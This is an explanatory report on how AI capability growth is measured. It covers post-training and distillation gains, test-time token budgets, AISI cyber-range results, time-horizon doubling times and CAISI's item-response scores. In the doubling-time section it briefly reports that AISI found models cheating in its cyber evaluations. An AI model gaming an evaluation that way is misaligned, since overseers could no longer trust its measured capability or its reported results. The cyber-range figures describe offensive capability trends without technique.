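Post-training can do so much with relatively few operations because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Suppose a pre-trained model gets a certain kind of mathematics problem right on 10% of its attempts. To turn it into a reasoning model, a developer might do the following:

1. Fine-tune the model on worked solutions so that it sets out its reasoning in steps.
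2. Have it write 50 solutions to each problem, of which about five will be correct.
3. Check the answers with a program, and adjust the parameters to make the reasoning in the correct solutions more probable.
4. Repeat this over thousands of problems, adding harder ones as the model improves.

A weak pre-trained model gains less, partly because a model that gets all 50 solutions wrong has no successes to learn from.

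Researchers can express the improvement as the extra pre-training compute that would have had the same effect. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks as much as roughly 10 times the pre-training compute would have.

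According to Erben and colleagues, post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, a quarter of what pre-training took. If the tenfold gain applied to this model, that additional 25% improved its scores as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would have. The gain would be smaller in subjects where a program can't check the answers, and a reasoning model also uses more compute on each task after training.

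In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more. That argument is weaker now that post-training can account for a fifth of training compute. Efficiency estimates mostly leave out the gains from post-training, because few developers disclose how much compute they used for it.

### How distillation makes a capability cheaper

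Distillation can also make a model look far more efficient than earlier ones. A large teacher model answers many prompts, or outputs probabilities for every possible next token, and the developer trains a smaller student model to reproduce that output.

The student model gets more information from each example than it would from ordinary text. A web page shows only the token that came next. After "The capital of France is", the teacher model's probabilities might also show that "located" would have been reasonable and that "banana" would not.

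Distillation can raise measured training efficiency even when total compute goes up, because the usual measures leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% as much compute as training the teacher, an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Anyone starting from scratch would have had to train the teacher too, using 103% of the original compute in total.

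Distillation mainly helps developers catch up. It reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but according to Epoch AI it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute. This is one reason Scher's estimates are higher than those for the frontier.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show that a newer model can be more capable with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more, although the exact figures are uncertain. It attributes the difference to OpenAI's focus on expanding the post-training of a smaller model.

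This broke with OpenAI's earlier practice. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each previous generation had been roughly 100 times as large as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been badly disappointed with GPT-4.5 because it seemed worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

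On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 2.65. The gap of 0.56 is about as much as the best models gained in a year. At the study's central value of k, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to close that gap by scaling alone. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5. Some of the reasoning models' advantage comes from the compute they use on each task, which doesn't count as training compute.

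### Are the most capable models still among the largest?

Defenders of training compute as a guide to capability can reply that large developers also benefit from better methods and use the savings to build more capable models. If one developer has 10^26 FLOP and another has 10^25, and both become three times as efficient, the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute. Reaching any fixed capability would take less and less compute, but the largest training runs would still produce the best models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute in this way, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but they also warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

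The most direct test is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which uses the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much training compute, release date and developer each contributed to the differences in score. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period studied and 88% in the last, when the best model was GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold. Both results fit the defenders' argument.

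The frontier result is less secure than it looks because the best early model in the data was Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. If Mertens and colleagues had started from GPT-4, they would have found much less growth in compute than the nearly 5,000-fold increase they report, and better methods would probably have explained more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues (2025) attribute more than half of the yearly gain at the frontier to better methods, though with wide uncertainty.

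The choice of test also matters. MMLU-Pro mainly tests knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that in mathematics, developers have been getting higher scores from the same compute.

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same developer, even after allowing for release date. Models near the top of the range used their compute about 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom. These differences matter little across the whole dataset, where training compute varied more than a thousandfold. But if the training compute of the 20 leading models all fell within a factor of ten, differences in efficiency could easily determine their ranking.

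The data end before GPT-5, which outperformed a model trained with more compute. The largest model is therefore not always the best, but GPT-5 could still be among the 20 largest. It is also unclear how much of their savings developers put into larger training runs, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, but there are too few public estimates for 2026 models to tell whether it did, or whether this year's best models are still among the largest.

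## How compute spent during a task changes measured capability

Part of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 came from compute it used while answering. Evaluators limit this test-time compute, so a low score may only mean the model ran out of tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* argued that evaluators should report capability as a curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on what the model can do.

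METR points out that when a model's score levels off at a low token budget, a single score at any reasonable budget captures most of what matters. But if extra tokens keep helping, two models could tie at 1 million tokens and score very differently at 50 million.

For years extra tokens rarely helped, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. That had changed by March 2026, when AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with Irregular, a company that runs private cyber evaluations. Recent models could use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual well. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

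Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

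A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. To choose a budget, Irregular proposes using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, and rises again at large ones, where failing runs continue long after a fatal mistake. An attacker might sensibly choose the budget where cost per success is lowest. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would need a higher limit, because some runs succeed only after that point.

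### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt (serial scaling) or split them across ten attempts (parallel scaling). One long attempt gives the model time to explore and fix mistakes, while separate attempts give it several chances to start well.

The task determines whether several short attempts work better than one long attempt. If a 1-million-token attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if the task takes at least 3 million tokens, all ten will fail, while a single long attempt might succeed.

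The 89% also applies only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but medical advice is much harder to check. METR cites research in which common ways of choosing among answers, such as majority voting, stopped helping after several hundred attempts when no automatic check was available.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that performance plateaued as attempts grew longer, and that parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the models were poor at recognising their own correct answers. However, the study left out methods that compress a model's earlier work to make room for more. AISI used such a method, which may be one reason it saw gains at much larger budgets.

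### The study behind the claim

AISI based its argument largely on experiments by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's existing results from two cyber evaluations, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had results on all seven.

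Each run in the main experiment worked like this:

1. The model received a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
2. Whenever its working text passed 130,000 tokens, it replaced the earlier part with a summary.
3. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the system had saved it.
4. The run ended when the model used up its budget, gave several answers in a row with the same meaning, or learned that it had succeeded.

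The researchers ran every task five times under each kind of feedback. They then compared the score at the budget that published evaluations typically use with the score at their own larger budget:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
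| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work in a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise, with margins of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

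AISI reports larger gains than the table shows because it uses a different starting point. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The gain on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam only went up to 5 million. AISI doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. Published software evaluations often allow well over 1 million tokens, so the table shows only the last part of the improvement on software tasks.

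On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running code. The models could still produce better answers, though. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%, but a patient would have no grader to pick out that answer. In longer attempts, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

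The same caution applies to the other benchmarks. Even when models received no feedback, the researchers gave credit if any of the submitted answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The main results therefore show whether a model can produce a correct answer, which is the right measure if the user can easily test answers.

Dividing the budget among ten attempts also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where success rose from 42% to 61%. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from dividing the budget on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt.

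McFadyen and colleagues measured how newer models had improved in reach, reliability and efficiency. A model's reach is the share of tasks it solved in at least two of five attempts, its reliability is how often it solved those tasks, and its efficiency is how few tokens it needed. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed, reliability on five and efficiency on four. If newer models were only more efficient, an older model could match them with a larger budget. Their greater reach means that older models could not have solved some tasks with any budget in the tests. However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

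The curves may also misstate how models perform with smaller budgets, because the researchers drew each curve from long runs, noting how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. METR warns that separate runs with smaller budgets would give the same results only if the model worked in the same way. A model that knows its budget might plan differently, as a person does when given a day for a job instead of a week.

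### The cyber ranges

AISI's clearest evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps, and the other simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

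Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to get that gain. The 59% seems to be a relative increase in steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company network at 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported at 100 million.

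Newer models also completed more steps with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. That is an almost sixfold increase, whereas using ten times as many tokens raised the average by at most about 60%. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

No model completed the company network in that study. The first to do so was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version and for GPT-5.5. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with the leading American models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI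 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All these runs had a limit of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Runs completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
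| Leading American models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The token limit was the same, so a larger budget can't explain these differences. The two versions of Mythos Preview had ten attempts each, so chance alone could plausibly produce the gap between them, although the later version also completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

The same token budget costs different amounts with different models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover about 70 runs with V4-Pro. That would be good value on tasks both models can solve, but it might achieve little on the company network, because V4-Pro did worse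 there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than Opus 4.6.

McFadyen and colleagues later qualified the finding that there is no plateau, reporting that two of the five models they examined on the company network had levelled off. They called a curve flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The two models were Sonnet 4.5, which was stuck at an early stage, and the later version of Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

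*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives another reason not to extend the straight line far beyond 100 million tokens. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated their solutions with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points with every tenfold increase in budget, because the best of 11 equally good attempts is ten times as likely to be among any given ten as to be the one left over. All the agent systems kept improving up to the largest budget, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank.

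By the end of 2026 AISI had a harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planned route to the goal. Both Astra models completed it in every uninterrupted run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Their scores were the same, but GPT-6 Astra was slower. Its median run took 42.6 hours, almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, as Help Net Security reported. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it had produced the best result on the company network, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

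None of these results shows that a model could break into a well-defended organisation. Nobody was defending the networks, and a configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI also compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens models need. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and for each one took the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded. The results followed a power law:

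tokens needed = c × (human time)^β

Here c is a constant and β is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person 100 times as long needs 100 times as many tokens if β is 1.0, and about 25 times as many (100^0.7) if β is 0.7.

A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens:

| Human time | Tokens needed if β = 0.7 | Tokens needed if β = 1.0 |
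|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.4 million | 0.25 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 hours | 2.6 million | 4 million |
| 20 hours | 8 million | 20 million |
| 100 hours | 25 million | 100 million |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model can finish the first two tasks but cannot finish the other three, however capable it is. An evaluator who attributed those failures to a lack of ability would put the model's limit at around three hours. A cap of 50 million tokens would make the 20-hour task possible in both cases, but the 100-hour task only if β is 0.7. AISI estimates that the 32-step company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

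AISI's rough summary of how token use grows with task length doesn't fit its own exponent well. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. But if a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, an exponent of 1.0 would give only 300,000 for an hour-long task.

The true exponent may be higher than the fitted one, because the data include only tasks that some model solved. A long task that needed more tokens than the cap allowed would be missing from the data. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the fitted line, and AISI has tested the relationship only in software and cyber work.

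### How the budget changes the trend

AISI tracks cyber progress with the 80% time horizon, and its published doubling times come from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI chose a low cap so that it could compare models over time and so that the best models would still fail some tasks.

A larger token budget lengthens the horizon by different amounts for different models. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Under the power law, 20 times as many tokens would be enough for tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The horizons grew only six- and sevenfold, so the token limit was only part of what had limited the models.

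Older models gain less from the extra tokens, and this makes the trend steeper. An invented pair of models released a year apart shows the effect:

| Token budget | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Doublings in the year | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 10 minutes | 80 minutes | 3 | 4 months |
| 50 million | 20 minutes | 9.3 hours | 4.8 | 2.5 months |

The larger budget doubles the older model's horizon but multiplies the newer model's by seven. The horizon therefore doubles 4.8 times in the year instead of 3, so the trend is 60% steeper even though the models and their release dates are the same.

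AISI found that the measured capability of models released over the past year doubled faster when the models could use more tokens per task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. A forecaster who used only the 2.5-million-token figures would underestimate how quickly well-funded users gain new abilities.

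The 60% figure is much less certain than the finding that newer models gain more. When AISI described its cyber suite earlier in 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. The later estimates fit the curves with a statistical penalty, which can produce a finite horizon even when a model succeeds at almost every task. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, the 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite, and the steeper trend depends heavily on such estimates.

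### Can test-time compute replace training compute?

If extra tokens improve a model's results, a developer might train a smaller model and let it work longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated this trade-off during a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 25 times as much compute at test time (1.4 orders of magnitude). The estimate does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view.

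It combines benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best in each group. To score 70% on GPQA-diamond, the science benchmark, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

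Those two numbers differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Either figure is consistent with earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more compute at test time. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the difference was about tenfold.

Counting tokens also overstates how much more compute a smaller model uses during a task, because it performs fewer operations per token. Under the corrected DeepMind formula, a balanced 10^25 FLOP model has 312 billion parameters and a 10^24 FLOP model has 96 billion. If the smaller model uses 14 to 25 times as many tokens, it performs about four to eight times as many operations.

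Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the model will do. Training the smaller model saves a developer 9 × 10^24 operations once, but every task then takes more compute. If the larger model needs 100,000 tokens per task, the smaller one uses about 2 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^17 more operations per task, which cancels the saving after roughly 20 million to 45 million tasks. A company that answers billions of questions would do better to train the larger model. Someone with a few thousand difficult tasks would use far less compute in total with the smaller one, if it could do them at all.

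Extra test-time compute often couldn't make up for less training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The clearest comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. It also gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, one of the easier tests. These results suggest that test-time compute replaces training compute better on easier tasks, since extra tokens widened the gap on the harder test, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes that it does so best on hard ones.

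The exchange rate is a rough estimate. The 14-fold difference comes from one score on one benchmark, and even Epoch AI's confident estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of three in either direction. The groups also mix models from different years. If the models with more training compute were also newer, better methods may explain part of their advantage. There were too few results to separate the effects of training compute, tokens and release date, or to tell whether the rate is changing.

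The philosopher Toby Ord is more worried, arguing that test-time compute could undermine rules based on training compute because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be made to perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla set out to test this argument. At 14 to 25 times as many tokens for each tenfold difference in training compute, the smaller model would need about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens to match the larger one. A task that took the larger model 100,000 tokens would take the smaller one 300 million to 1.6 billion.

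Ruiloba Portilla replies that the smaller model would reach its plateau long before then. That is a good answer for exam questions, but evidence from longer tasks gives it less support. AISI's cyber results were mostly still improving at 50 million to 100 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not. But these were leading models, so the results don't show that a much smaller one could keep improving for as long.

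Ord's second argument is harder to answer. A developer could have a model spend a great deal of compute finding good answers, train the next model to produce them directly, and repeat the process, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ruiloba Portilla found that this is becoming cheaper, with the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falling 73-fold a year on the median estimate, although other ways of averaging gave anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Developers have also been training smaller models on more text than DeepMind's formula recommends, which lowers the cost of each answer. Neither trend shows that developers are training models this way. If they are, the compute used to produce those answers would generally count towards the next model's total under the European Commission's rules.

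## Capability growth measured against release dates

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, plot their main trends against release date, not training compute. AISI estimates how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete doubles. CAISI gives each model a score and estimates how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. These charts show how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from training compute.

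### From test results to a doubling time

To find a model's time horizon, evaluators fit a curve to its successes and failures. The usual choice is the S-shaped function that researchers also use for benchmark scores, with task length measured in doublings:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = b × log2(h / t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and b are those that make the observed results most probable.

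Suppose the program estimates an h of 60 minutes and a b of 0.7 for an invented model, Cedar. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so x is 1.4 and Cedar's chance of success is 80%. Its 80% time horizon is therefore about 15 minutes. On an eight-hour task, x is −2.1 and the chance is 11%. If b were 0.4, Cedar would still have a 50% horizon of one hour, but its 80% horizon would be about five minutes.

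The method can find an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If the model solves every task, any sufficiently long horizon fits the results.

The doubling time comes from a second fit, to the horizons of the best models at each date. Suppose the record was 5 minutes in January 2025, 9 minutes in May, 22 minutes in October and 40 minutes in March 2026. It would have doubled three times in 14 months, or once every 4.7 months. Fitting a straight line to all four horizons on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 4.6 months.

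With so few models, one new result can change the trend. If another model reached eight hours in June 2026, the fitted doubling time would fall from 4.6 months to 3.0.

### AISI's cyber estimates

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The 50% time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time.

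One reason is that AISI tested later, improved versions of some pre-2025 models but plotted them at their original release dates. This makes the older models look too capable for their age and the trend too flat.

In February 2026, AISI produced a new internal estimate of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, using only models released since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The earlier estimate of 8 months also covered the slower progress of 2023 and early 2024, so part of the drop comes from the later starting date.

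Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Its tests could hardly settle the question, because even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The upper limits on their horizons are therefore very uncertain.

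The 4.7-month estimate is more secure because it doesn't include those two models. AISI repeated the calculation, leaving out one of the other models each time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times per year.

The task lengths are another source of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If all the estimates were double the true times, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for long tasks were too high, the error would lengthen newer models' horizons more than older ones', and progress would look faster than it was. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Any cheating that evaluators counted as success would also lengthen the horizons.

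### Other measurements of the same trend

AISI checked its result against METR's data on software tasks. It estimated that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own figure, even though the tasks are different. However, the two organisations tested many of the same models, so their agreement is better evidence that the measurements are sound than that the trend will last.

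Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also measured cyber horizons, with the help of ten security professionals. It found that they had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Given 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about three hours.

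| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, using METR's data | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.0 to 4.2 months | 7 to 8 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
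| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | Past year | 67 to 91 days | 16 to 44 times |

The July figures, for the usual 2.5-million-token limit, are the least reliable in the table because they depend on models that could complete nearly all of AISI's tasks. A 44-fold yearly increase would turn a two-hour horizon into an 88-hour one, far longer than the longest task AISI had described.

AISI does not seem to have published a newer doubling time as of December 2026. Its latest evidence comes from Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. AISI also said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

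AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so AISI's specialists underestimated the pace of progress. But a doubling time can't be calculated from a single range. Each of the three models AISI tried either always solved the range or always failed, so the results don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to solving it or how much harder a network the Astra models could handle.

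### What AISI thinks drives progress

The Trends Report attributes progress in general-purpose AI largely to better algorithms, more and better data, and more training compute. It adds that agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, have recently sped up progress. AISI does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

AISI plotted the best performance so far on software and cyber tasks against model release date. In late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded on more than 40%. On cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years of experience, the success rate rose from under 9% to 50% over about two years.

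Some of this improvement came from changes outside the model. An agent needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and may divide its work into steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best scaffold, the model could reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it needed with an ordinary scaffold.

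Outside developers' scaffolds had an even larger effect on the software benchmark SWE-bench. In late 2024 the best of them raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. The difference had shrunk by the time of the report, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy.

None of these gains needed more training compute. Later tests that use the same simple scaffold for every model, as AISI does for its time horizons, leave out most of the progress that comes from better scaffolding. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the results are a worse guide to what a skilled user can do.

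AISI warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast. The report doesn't name the models in its charts, so outsiders can't replot the results using estimates of the models' training compute.

### CAISI's capability score

CAISI combines many benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In an exam, two students who each answer half the questions correctly may not be equally good if one had a harder paper. Item response theory estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual tasks as the questions:

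chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. CAISI weights subject areas equally, and benchmarks equally within each area, so a large benchmark doesn't dominate the score.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and each 200-point increase by about three. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3.

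| Lead over a weaker model | Odds multiplied by | Chance on a task the weaker model solves 50% of the time | Chance on a task the weaker model solves 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 3.2 | 76% | 26% |
| 400 points | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 600 points | 32 | 97% | 78% |

The method can also compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one harder, each made up of equally difficult tasks. An old model solves 50% of the easy test. A newer model solves 80% of the easy test and 30% of the harder one. The latest model, which took only the harder test, solves 60% of it. The newer model's odds of solving a task are four times the old model's, and the latest model's are 3.5 times the newer one's. The latest model's odds should therefore be 14 times the old model's, a lead of about 460 points.

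CAISI still uses results from older tests such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro to place earlier models on the same chart as recent ones. This is an advantage over the JRC's weighted sum, whose scale changes whenever officials replace a benchmark.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to chart American and Chinese progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

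CAISI converted the score into a lag by comparing it with those of earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. In DeepSeek's own published results, however, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI's results include these:

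| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
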